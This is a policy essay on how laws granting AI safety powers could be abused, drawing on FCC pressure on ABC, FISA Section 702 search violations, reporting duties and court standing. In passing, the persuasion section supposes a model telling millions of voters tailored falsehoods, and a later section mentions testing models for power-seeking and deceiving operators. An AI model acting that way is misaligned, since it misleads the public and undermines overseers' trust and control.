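The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, has been under a general ban on censorship since 1934. According to the U.S. Code's *§ 326. Censorship*, nothing in the Communications Act gives it "the power of censorship", and it may not impose any condition that interferes with free speech by radio. But the same Act tells the FCC to grant and renew licences in the "public interest", which is hard to judge without considering what a station broadcasts.

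In 1978 the Supreme Court had to reconcile these provisions after a radio station spent part of an afternoon broadcasting the comedian George Carlin's monologue about swear words. It held that section 326 stops the FCC from editing programmes in advance, but lets it consider them afterwards, including when it decides whether to renew a station's licence.

Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, has relied heavily on the public interest standard. In September 2025 he publicly threatened action over remarks by Jimmy Kimmel, an ABC late-night host, about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. ABC took Kimmel off the air for several days. In April 2026, during a row over a Kimmel joke that had offended President Trump, the FCC ordered an early review of the licences of all eight stations ABC owns. Butts (2026), in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*, reported that these reviews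 were not due until October 2028. The FCC's official reason was the company's diversity policies, but in July, Reason's *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect* (2026) reported that Carr had also linked renewal to a programming decision.

Carr defended his actions against ABC by telling Fox Business that broadcasters get free use of public airwaves worth billions of dollars and "in exchange, you have to operate in the public interest", which to him rules out distorting the news (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*). The argument has some legal basis. Congress wrote the public interest standard, and in 1969 the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring stations to cover both sides of public controversies, partly because frequencies were scarce. But that rule applied to every station, which is very different from singling out one network whose comedian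 annoyed the president. A bipartisan group of former senior FCC officials urged the agency to drop its investigations of ABC, according to Techdirt's *Former FCC Officials Line Up To Blast Brendan Carr’s Lawless Censorship* (2026).

On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington blocked the reviews while the case continues. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she based her decision on the First Amendment's ban on retaliation. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences over its editorial decisions, and concluded that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". The FCC argued that she had to wait until it refused a renewal. She disagreed, reasoning that the threat of losing a licence is enough to make an ordinary broadcaster cautious.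 The preliminary ruling finds only that ABC is likely to win (CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*), and the FCC says it will appeal.

The court's order came three weeks after the election. By then ABC had changed its programmes. Its lawyers told the court that *The View*, a daytime talk show, had stopped inviting political candidates before the autumn elections, and that Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, had gone on YouTube instead of television. ABC made these claims to win a case, but they are consistent with the public record of threats.

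Section 326 did not prevent any of this. It forbids censorship, but an official who wants to punish a station can call the action a licence review and give diversity policy as the reason. The station then has to prove that this reason is a pretext, which ABC could do largely because Trump and Carr had made their views public. A more specific rule would have been harder to evade. Congress could have forbidden the FCC to call in a licence early except on a short list of grounds, such as a criminal conviction or a transfer of ownership, and a judge could have quickly checked whether one of them applied.

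A government could use its contracts to offer AI developers a bargain similar to the one broadcasters accept for using public airwaves. A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn published in March 2026 would have the White House budget office enforce "Unbiased AI Principles" in federal contracting, including truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The Federal Trade Commission would audit high-risk systems for viewpoint discrimination. CEI, a free-market think tank, warns in *Trump’s AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* that a future progressive administration could use the same powers to impose the censorship that the bill is supposed to prevent. The warning is sound whichever party holds office, because an official auditing a model for neutrality on a subject such as abortion first has to decide what a neutral answer would be.

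### What "solely" lets through

American surveillance law protects opinions with a narrower clause. Under FISA, a judge may not find that an American is an agent of a foreign power "solely upon the basis of activities protected by the first amendment". The clause stops officials from wiretapping someone merely for giving speeches.

A ban on surveillance based solely on protected activities does little once officials have anything else to cite. In *United States v. Rosen* (2006), two lobbyists for a pro-Israel group challenged FISA surveillance and argued that they had been doing ordinary political work. The judge held that the government could rely partly on protected activities as long as it also relied on unprotected ones. In 2013 a FISA court judge went further under a similar clause about business records. He approved a request even though the American target's alleged conduct seemed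 to be protected speech, because other people's conduct also supported the investigation.

The word "solely" lets investigators consider speech alongside other evidence, as they should when a man praises a terrorist group online and then buys explosives. But the clause sets no minimum for how much the other evidence must contribute. Under an AI law with a "solely" clause, officials could list a developer's public criticism of the government as a reason for an order, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, provided they added a technical concern. A better clause would let officials use speech as a lead but require the remaining evidence to meet the legal test without it. The man with the explosives would still be a suspect, and the developer would face an order only if its model was dangerous enough to justify one regardless of the criticism.

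### Dangerous knowledge and added capability

An AI safety law cannot ignore content altogether. Instructions for making a virus more contagious are dangerous because of the information they contain, and nobody can recognise them without reading them. Mark and Scher accept that such instructions are probably speech and that guarding against them will probably require filters that look at content.

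Officials can read a model's output without making its message the legal test. They can test how much the model adds to what people can do. Researchers might give one group of novices internet access and two other groups internet access plus a different model each, then set them all a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills as making a weapon. Suppose 4 in 100 succeed with the internet alone, 6 in 100 with the first model and 40 in 100 with the second. The second model adds a dangerous capability, regardless of any political or religious views in its output.

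The American definitions of catastrophic risk exclude publicly available information, which is a simple version of this test. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little to the danger and falls outside the definitions. Under California's SB 53, information counts as publicly available only if it can be found in a source other than an AI foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same instructions.

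The exclusion is less clear when a model combines facts from fifty scientific papers into one working method. Each fact is public, but a novice could not have found and assembled them. A developer could argue that the information was already public, while a regulator could argue that the method was not. Comparing groups of novices avoids this argument because it measures what they achieve. But it is slow and expensive, so officials facing an emergency might have to rely on experts' estimates.

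Under a capability test, extremist text mostly falls outside the safety power. The internet already has plenty of manifestos praising massacres, and another one barely increases anyone's ability to kill. If a model's manifesto included new and effective instructions for a biological weapon, only the instructions would count. Countries that prohibit extremist propaganda can still prosecute people for publishing it. A court would then judge a particular text, and nobody would have to withdraw a model that millions of people use for other things.

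### Persuasion and elections

Capability tests work much less well for persuasion. "Harmful manipulation" is one of the four risks the EU's code of practice concentrates on. The code describes it, roughly, as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The description doesn't favour any political view, and it particularly emphasises influence that people cannot detect. The danger is real, since a model could hold private conversations with millions of voters and invent a different falsehood for each.

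Everyone agrees that biological weapons are harmful, so a test doesn't have to settle that. An experiment on persuasion can measure how many people change their minds, but it can't establish whether the change is bad. Suppose one model persuades 8% of hesitant parents to vaccinate their children, and another persuades 8% of willing parents to refuse. The models are equally persuasive, so an official who calls only the second one harmful is judging the message. She may be right about vaccines, but her successor may hold the opposite view.

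Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by regulating methods, such as impersonating a real person or running thousands of fake accounts. Since 2019 California has banned the use of bots that pose as people to deceive voters. Rules against falsehood itself are riskier. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a Kamala Harris parody video sued. European courts are more willing to accept limits on speech, so the EU can go further.

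The code asks developers to assess and reduce manipulation, which is a fairly mild requirement. Using manipulation as a ground for withdrawing a model would be much more dangerous, particularly in the weeks before an election. A legislature that wants to let officials halt a model for manipulation should limit the term to concealed or fraudulent methods. Officials would then have no remedy against a model that was extraordinarily persuasive without concealment or fraud. Such a model might do great damage, but so could a government with the power to ban persuasive arguments.

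### Stopping a model before release

American courts are most hostile to orders that forbid speech in advance, called prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. To get such an order, the government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

In 1979, a judge blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that a nuclear war would end everyone's freedom of speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether he was right.

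The Supreme Court also has not decided whether an AI model is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat its parts differently. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them partly to communicate with each other. It probably does not protect a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. The model's answers are probably protected, both as the speech of the person using it and because the public has a right to receive information. The government therefore could not justify an order removing the weights only on the ground that the weights are unprotected, because the order would also stop the answers, as in Nichols's example of the newspaper's ink.

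Mark and Scher argue that a licensing system could survive if it resembled the rules the Supreme Court set for film censors in 1965. They list four safeguards:

1. The law sets clear standards for approval.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. The developer can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

Mark and Scher also think content-neutral safety tests, such as tests of whether a model tries to gain power or deceive its operators, would make the system easier to defend. Critics can answer that a model's conduct consists largely of text, and that training it to pass a safety test may also change its political answers. Mark and Scher take both points seriously and advise lawmakers to prepare for strict scrutiny.

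A well-drafted law might pass even that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. If the government may ban such training because it might indirectly help terrorists, it can probably ban AI models from giving them instructions for making a virus. But the decision should also worry anyone who fears repurposing, because it shows how far judges will defer to the government when it invokes terrorism.

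The four safeguards would slow officials down, though a court could let a short halt stand while it heard the case. Delay matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Once a developer releases the weights, people can copy them, and an order to withdraw them would be as useless as an order against *The Progressive* after the other newspaper had published. Officials would have to act before release, based on tests and predictions. A developer that keeps its weights on its own computers can switch a model off later, so for those models the government could more often wait for evidence of danger.

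## Public reporting on each use of a power

A limit on a safety power does little if nobody finds out when an official breaks it. A developer will notice if the government halts its model, but its employees may never learn that an investigator searched a safety file for their names. American surveillance law has relied on reporting duties since 1968, because people seldom know when the government is listening to them.

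### Four forms of reporting

Suppose a law lets a minister order changes to AI models to prevent attacks with biological weapons. In the first year she issues ten orders, all about models that could help someone make a virus. In the second year she issues ten more, but eight of them concern models whose answers have embarrassed the government. The form of reporting that the law requires determines what outsiders learn about these orders.

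- *Notice to the person affected.* Each developer receives its own order and the reasons for it. A developer can see that its order has nothing to do with viruses, but not that seven others are just as odd.
- *Reports to legislators.* A committee receives all twenty orders, including any secret parts, and can see the pattern. But its members may belong to the minister's party, and secrecy rules may prevent the rest from telling anyone.
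- *Published orders.* Journalists, voters and rival developers can compare the orders. An order that explains how to get dangerous answers from a model would help attackers, so officials have to remove some details or wait until the developer has fixed the fault.
- *Aggregate counts.* The government publishes only the total, which is ten in both years.

Governments prefer counts because counts reveal nothing to an enemy. But in this example, the count stays the same while the purpose of the power changes almost completely.

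A count can also rise for a harmless reason. The National Security Agency (NSA) normally hides Americans' identities in its intelligence reports, but other agencies can ask for them. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities on request in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The whole increase came from one report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure.

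### The Wiretap Report

Reporting on criminal wiretaps is much more informative. Each January, federal and state judges tell the Administrative Office of the United States Courts about every wiretap order that expired in the previous year and every application they refused. They give the suspected crime, the length of the order and the agency that asked for it. In March, prosecutors report separately on the same orders, adding how many people investigators overheard, roughly how many conversations were incriminating, what the operation cost, and how many arrests and convictions followed. In June, the office sends Congress the annual Wiretap Report, whose published tables list each order.

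Readers can see from these tables whether wiretaps for one kind of crime are becoming more common, or whether a particular county's wiretaps hardly ever catch anyone. The number of authorised wiretaps fell from 4,148 in 2015 to 2,245 in 2021. The people named in an order also get notice, normally within 90 days after the wiretap ends, although a judge can postpone it.

Prosecutors would find it hard to hide a wiretap from this system, because judges report the same order independently and neither group compiles the results. If a prosecutor sends nothing, the tables show that the report is missing. The Justice Department has been less reliable when it compiles the figures itself. It must report to Congress each year on its use of pen registers, devices that record which numbers a telephone dials, but it delivered the reports for 1999 to 2003 all at once, in November 2004.

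### What the FBI may search for under Section 702

The Wiretap Report leaves out foreign intelligence surveillance, and the public learns much less about it. Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The special FISA court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, but it doesn't approve each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025. When one of them writes to an American, the agencies get the American's messages too.

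The FBI receives the communications of about 3% of the targets, those relevant to its own national security investigations. Its agents can search this material for an American's name, telephone number or email address without a warrant. According to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), an agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, must tailor the search to find it, and must have specific facts suggesting that the material contains it. Until 2024, agents could also search solely for evidence of a crime.

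From about 2016, Justice Department reviewers found more and more searches that broke the rule, many of them by agents who had fundamentally misunderstood it. In 2018 the FISA court held that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Agents still made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, according to the encyclopaedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the attack on the Capitol, journalists and members of Congress. One search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and reviewers found adequate grounds for only eight of the search terms.

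The public learned most of this in May and July 2023, when the government released edited versions of the court's opinions. No count of uses would have revealed it, because a use involving a donor is counted the same as one involving a suspected spy.

### Why the number of searches fell

In 2022, the government first published the number of FBI searches for Americans. Each year's figures run from December to November, and the FBI has since changed its search systems and how it counts searches.

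| Year | Searches for Americans | Changes that affect the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Included repeated searches for the same term |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Agents had to choose to include Section 702 material; the FBI stopped counting repeats |
| 2023 | 57,094 | New penalties for agents who repeatedly broke the rule through carelessness |
| 2024 | 5,518 | New law required approval in advance; one search tool went uncounted |
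| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI switched off that tool early in the year; a similar one reportedly went uncounted |

The new counting method explains only a small part of the fall. Without repeats, the 2021 figure would have been just under 3 million, so the number still fell by 96% the following year. But 2021 was unusual because about 1.9 million of its searches were part of one effort to identify possible victims of foreign hackers, and many were presumably meant to protect those people.

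Until June 2021, agents searching the FBI's files automatically searched Section 702 material as well, unless they opted out. The FBI's most important change of 2021 was to make them opt in instead. It did this before it had published any count, so public embarrassment cannot have caused the change. Reporting to the FISA court probably did. Justice Department reviewers had been telling the court about violations for years, and the court kept demanding improvements. DOJ OIG concluded that oversight brought the violations to light and led the FBI to make reforms.

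Publication had more effect in 2024. Congress had learned from the released opinions whom the FBI was searching for, and a proposal to require warrants failed in the House by a single vote. Congress instead passed the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, which requires agents to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer and record a reason before they search for an American. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The Act also bans searches solely for evidence of a crime, except to meet legal duties of disclosure or to prevent death or serious injury.

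These rules probably account for much of the 90% fall in 2024, but some of that fall may be undesirable. FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general they worried that agents had stopped making searches they should make and might miss a threat. Some blamed "audit fatigue". A low count doesn't show whether agents have stopped searching for journalists or for terrorists' contacts.

### Searches that the FBI did not count

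The 2024 and 2025 figures are also incomplete. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for a warrant requirement, describes a filter that let agents call up a foreign target's communications, choose a name from a list of the target's contacts, and read that person's messages. The FBI did not classify this as a search, so it did not count these uses. Agents probably also skipped the approvals and written reasons that the new law required. The Justice Department discovered the filter in August 2024, but the FBI did not disable it until early 2025. The department said it lacked the historical data to check whether agents had used the filter properly.

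The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, takes a milder view, describing the filter as a dropdown menu for narrowing a search. An agent had to start from a foreign target, so the filter was less powerful than a search of the whole database. But the result could be the same, since the agent still read a chosen American's messages without anyone's approval.

In March 2026, the FISA court issued a secret opinion. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that also favours warrants, cites press reports that the opinion describes a second, similar FBI filter and comparable tools at the NSA and CIA. If those reports are right, all three agencies' 2025 counts are too low.

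The government's one-page summary, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for searches concerning Americans. The rate covers only what the FBI had identified as such searches. An agency that can decide what counts as a search can raise its reported compliance rate without changing what its agents read.

A breakdown by purpose can also show readers that the use of a power has changed, even if the total stays the same. Since January 2025 the FBI has had to estimate why it searches for Americans. Of the 7,413 search terms it reported for 2025, 786 were mainly meant to protect the person concerned and 3,934 concerned someone under investigation. About 2,700 were in neither group, partly because the FBI started tracking purposes a month into the reporting year. If the FBI later searched for fewer victims and more suspects, these figures would show it.

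ODNI publishes one figure for all targets, with no similar breakdown. In 2024 Congress added the international drug trade to the subjects that count as foreign intelligence, and the FISA court approved collection on it in April 2025. The number of targets rose by 20% that year. ODNI describes this as in line with earlier increases, but nobody outside the government can tell how much of the rise came from collection on the drug trade.

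### The 2026 renewal

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it for three years, with larger criminal penalties for abuse (Peller and Pecorin, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate did not accept the bill. The next day Congress extended the law only until 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

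Part of the dispute was about the secret March opinion, which members of Congress could read but could not discuss in detail in public. Representative Thomas Massie wrote that it raised "serious concerns" about the FBI and that he would vote against renewal, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the government to publish the opinion within 15 days to inform the debate. The government had not published it when the extension ran out.

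Congress then let Section 702 lapse for the first time since 2008, though not mainly because of anything in a report. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) blamed the collapse of negotiations on one of President Trump's appointments. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection has continued because court orders issued before the lapse remain valid until they expire. The current order probably expires on 17 March 2027. By mid-November, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), Congress had not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill.

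Letting Section 702 lapse permanently in response to the FBI's violations would give up a major source of intelligence. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, according to the government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. If Congress considers the programme valuable but the FBI's searches improper, it needs a narrower remedy, such as a warrant requirement.

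### When the meaning of the law is secret

Counts are most misleading when a programme rests on a secret interpretation of the law. In 2006 the FISA court accepted that the records of nearly every American's phone calls could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations, because investigators might later find a useful connection among them. The government told Congress each year how many applications it had made for business records of all kinds, and in 2012 there were 212. A single order could require a telephone company to hand over all its customers' call records for three months, but most readers would have assumed that the 212 applications covered 212 suspects, or perhaps a few thousand.

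Some members of Congress knew how the government had interpreted the law. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" to learn of the interpretation, but he could not tell them what it was. The public found out in June 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked an order. Two years later, after the government's lawyers had to defend the interpretation in open court, a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme.

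In 2015 Congress required the government to review important FISA court opinions for publication, and in 2024 it set a limit of 180 days for each review. In 2025 the government published the court's March opinion on Section 702 after 178 days. The review of the March 2026 opinion was under way by 30 April, so the limit passed in late October at the latest. The anoni.net community reported on 4 December that it was still unpublished. The limit applies to the review and does not guarantee publication, and the law sets no penalty for missing it.

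The government has a fair reason for some secrecy, since an opinion that describes how a filter works might help a foreign spy avoid it. But a court can usually explain what "relevant" or "search" means without revealing whom the government is watching. Similarly, if a minister's lawyers decided that an "imminent" risk in an AI statute includes one ten years away, they could publish that interpretation without disclosing a particular model's weaknesses.

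### Reports under the National Emergencies Act

The *National Emergencies Act* of 1976 sets a fixed timetable for reports, but it has not restrained presidents much. A president who declares an emergency must specify which emergency powers he intends to use. He must then report to Congress on the government's spending under the emergency within 90 days after each six-month period. Presidents have sent some of these reports late and others not at all, and a late or missing report does not end the emergency.

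Even a report filed on time would reveal little about why a power was used, because the National Emergencies Act requires the report to state total expenditure. It would not show, for example, whether the president had imposed a tariff to protect the economy or to punish a foreign court. The Act also required both Houses to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but neither voted on ending one until 2019. Hardly anyone in Congress was using the reports, so the president's staff had little reason to make them informative.

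### Removing the people who check

Counts and published opinions are more useful when someone with access to secret files can check them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body that Congress created after the September 11 attacks, has this access. In 2023 its three Democratic members outvoted its two Republicans and recommended court approval for the FBI's searches for Americans. President Trump dismissed the three Democrats in January 2025, which left the board with one member, too few for a quorum.

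Two of the three dismissed members sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton of the federal district court in Washington ruled their dismissal unlawful, although the statute does not expressly protect members from removal. He reasoned that the board could not oversee a president who could dismiss its members at will. An appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The board, known as PCLOB, still published a report on Section 702 in 2026, which credited the approval rules with helping to reduce violations. That may be right, but the members who had argued that internal approval was not enough were no longer on the board to dissent.

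By law, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing inspectors general, who audit federal departments from within. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email with immediate effect. In September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate those who had sued, because he could give Congress notice and dismiss them again a month later.

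The Justice Department's inspector general was not among those dismissed, and his office reported on the FBI's searches that October. It found that the FBI's own audit office, which Attorney General William Barr had ordered the bureau to create in 2020, had always been understaffed. In March 2025 the FBI told the auditors that it would move them into another division and eliminate their director's post. The director resigned in April.

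The Supreme Court has done little to protect these officials from dismissal. In May 2025 it let the president remove members of two independent labour agencies while their lawsuits continued, but suggested that the Federal Reserve was different. Its 2026 ruling for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, fits that distinction. Congress therefore can't assume that an AI safety auditor would keep her job after criticising the president. The Wiretap Report is better protected because it relies on hundreds of judges across the country, whom the president cannot dismiss.

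### Making a missing report costly

In most of these cases, officials lost nothing by reporting late or leaving something out. Legislators could change this by making the report a condition of using the power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a bill with sponsors from both parties, takes this approach to emergency searches under Section 702. Agents would generally need a court order to read an American's messages. If someone's life were in danger, they could read the messages first, but only if they explained the circumstances to the FISA court and congressional committees within 14 days. Without that report, the exception would not apply, and the government could not use the messages in any investigation or trial.

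The bill's definition of a search also includes picking messages, by hand or automatically, out of a set that an agent has already retrieved. That would cover the FBI's filters. A reporting duty for AI powers needs a similarly broad definition of use that includes informal requests to a developer. Otherwise officials could replace orders with phone calls and report a fall in the number of orders.

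An order halting a model could lapse unless the minister sent it, with her reasons, to a court within three days. The court's staff could number each order and publish the number at once, so everyone would know the order existed. They could then publish the text after the developer had fixed the fault. The Commerce Department did neither with its export-control order to Anthropic in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act would at least require officials to send emergency orders to Congress.

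Automatic lapse could let a model capable of helping terrorists return to the market because of a clerical mistake. A judge could prevent that by extending the order for a day or two while the minister corrects it. The deadline should be short, but the first report can be brief because officials will be busy dealing with the emergency.

The time limit also has to run from the order itself. If it ran from the report, an official could keep the order in force by not reporting it. American presidents have used a version of this tactic with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, under which a report that troops have entered hostilities starts a 60-day limit on military action. The limit is supposed to run even if the president fails to report. But presidents have sent Congress well over a hundred reports on military deployments, and only one, in 1975, cited the provision that starts the limit.

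## Who can go to court over a misuse

Officials can avoid a lawsuit over even a widely known misuse of power if nobody is entitled to bring one. To have standing in a US federal court, a claimant must show that she has suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury of her own, that the act she challenges is the cause, and that a ruling in her favour could remedy it. This rule keeps judges from supervising the government on behalf of anyone who dislikes a policy.

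A developer that receives an order to withdraw its model meets these conditions easily. An injured person has much more trouble meeting them when officials act in secret, because she can't prove her injury, or when they act through a private company, because she can't prove who caused it.

### Five guesses about surveillance

In 2008, on the day Congress added section 702 to FISA, a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued to have it struck down. They were Americans who often talked to people abroad whom intelligence agencies might want to monitor. One of the lawyers, Scott McKay, had defended a client against terrorism charges. Under earlier law, the government had intercepted about 10,000 of the client's phone calls and 20,000 of his emails.

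In the US Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), five of the nine justices dismissed the case. They held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the claimants' injury depended on five guesses:

1. The government would target the claimants' foreign contacts, since section 702 forbids it to target Americans.
2. It would use section 702 and not some other method, such as an ordinary FISA order or help from a foreign intelligence service.
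3. The FISA court would approve the government's procedures.
4. The government would succeed in intercepting the contacts' messages.
5. Those messages would include some to or from the claimants.

If each guess had an independent 90% chance of being right, all five would be right about 59% of the time, so the injury would be more likely than not but far from certain. The majority accepted that courts sometimes require only a "substantial risk" of harm, but thought the claimants had not shown that either. Justice Breyer, dissenting with three others, thought interception was as likely as most events that common sense predicts, because the government had the motive, the equipment and a record of doing it.

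The claimants also pointed to money they were already spending, for example on travelling to meet people they were now afraid to telephone. The majority answered that nobody can "manufacture standing" by paying to avoid an uncertain harm, because a claimant could then lower the standard of proof just by spending money.

At the hearing, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was intercepting the claimants' messages. Justice Alito, who wrote the majority opinion, objected that a terrorist could then file a lawsuit and learn whether he was under surveillance from whether the judge dismissed it. This is a real problem for any secret power.

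The majority denied that its ruling put section 702 beyond the reach of the courts. The FISA court reviews the government's procedures, an internet company can challenge an order to help, and the government must notify anyone it intends to use the results against in court. But when the justices relied on that last safeguard, prosecutors were not notifying defendants if the evidence came indirectly from section 702. The Justice Department changed its practice later in 2013. Agron Hasbajrami, whom the FBI had arrested on terrorism charges in 2011, was notified in 2014, after he had pleaded guilty. In December 2024, a federal judge in New York ruled that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for his messages without a warrant. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

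### What a leaked order proved

A little over three months after *Clapper*, Edward Snowden leaked the phone records order, which was addressed to a Verizon company. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, and it sued within a week. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit appeals court found that the ACLU had standing because it no longer had to guess whether officials had collected its records. The government's own orders showed that they had.

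The government replied that the ACLU had suffered no injury unless an analyst had looked at those records. The judges disagreed. They treated the collection itself as a seizure, complete when it happened, and added that the government's computers searched every record in the database each time an analyst ran a query. On this reasoning, people whose chatbot conversations end up in an AI safety office's files could sue over the collection, even if only software had read those conversations.

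The government also argued that Congress had meant only the telephone companies to challenge such orders. The court thought the companies had "little incentive" to do so, because they did not want to antagonise the government, the statute protected them from liability if they obeyed, and the privacy at stake was their customers'. An AI developer that receives a demand for its users' conversations is in much the same position.

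The government warned that millions of customers might sue. The judges answered that this risk existed only because the government had collected millions of people's records.

The ACLU's success depended on Snowden's illegal disclosure of the order. Even strong public evidence may not be enough. In 2021 another appeals court accepted that Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had produced enough evidence of NSA surveillance for a trial on its standing. But the court dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

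### Complaints without proof in Europe

European human rights law makes it easier to challenge secret surveillance. Roman Zakharov, a Russian publisher, complained that mobile operators had to install equipment that let the security service listen to any call. He had no evidence that anyone had listened to his. In December 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in his favour. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy* explains that, under certain conditions, the mere existence of secret surveillance can make someone a victim.

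Earlier cases had followed two approaches, one of which required an applicant to show a reasonable likelihood that the authorities held information about her. *Zakharov* replaced them with a single test. The law must be able to affect the applicant, either because she belongs to a group it targets or because it covers all users of a service. If her own country offers an effective remedy to people who suspect surveillance, she must also show that something about her situation puts her at risk. Without such a remedy, she need not show this. Russia's remedies were useless to Zakharov because they required proof of interception, and the authorities didn't tell people that their calls had been intercepted.

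The second question gives governments a reason to provide a remedy at home. Britain's is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine the intelligence agencies' secret files. In 2015 it told Amnesty International, whose American branch had lost in *Clapper*, that the British agency GCHQ had kept some of Amnesty's communications for longer than the rules allowed. Amnesty had not needed to prove this beforehand. A privacy group's online campaign then generated more than 600 complaints to the tribunal, which in 2016 began requiring complainants to show that they were potentially at risk.

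*Zakharov* did little for Russians, because generous standing rules only help where the government obeys the court. In the same month as the judgment, Russia passed a law allowing its constitutional court to declare Strasbourg rulings unenforceable, and it left the Strasbourg system in 2022.

### Pressure through a private company

Officials can try to silence someone by threatening a company that person depends on. In 2018 Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their legal violations if they stopped insuring gun groups, especially the National Rifle Association (NRA). Lloyd's soon cut ties with the NRA. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the NRA had a plausible First Amendment claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private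 Speech* (2024) explains that, under the ruling, officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing views they dislike.

The NRA still recovered nothing from Vullo. In July 2025 an appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law was already clear. According to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025), the judges pointed to the "markedly attenuated link" between lawful enforcement against an insurer and the NRA's speech. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case again in February 2026.

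Four weeks after *Vullo*, the US Supreme Court rejected a much larger claim of the same kind in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users complained that dozens of Biden administration officials had pressed Facebook, Twitter and other platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections, and they sought an order against future pressure. The Court held, by six votes to three, that none of them had standing. To connect a past removal to the government, a claimant had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted her posts on it. She also had to show that the same thing was likely to happen again.

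Most of the claimants failed at the first stage because the platforms had their own policies against medical misinformation and had enforced them before the officials got involved. Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest, but the White House had largely stopped contacting Facebook about the subject by the time she sued. Justice Barrett wrote that the connection between pressure and removal would have been decisive if the claimants had been seeking compensation for past harm. In practice, such compensation is almost impossible to get, because the Court refused in 2022 to let people claim damages from federal officials for First Amendment retaliation without a statute authorizing it.

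The claimants also asserted a right to hear other people whose posts had disappeared. The Court called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue over anyone's censorship. It said a listener needs a specific connection to the speaker.

The claimants in *Murthy* later gained some protection because the government changed hands and the Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reports that, for ten years, the decree bars the Surgeon General's office and two federal agencies from threatening five platforms over protected speech. Only the claimants can use the decree, and it covers only their own accounts. Agencies may still tell a platform that a post is wrong.

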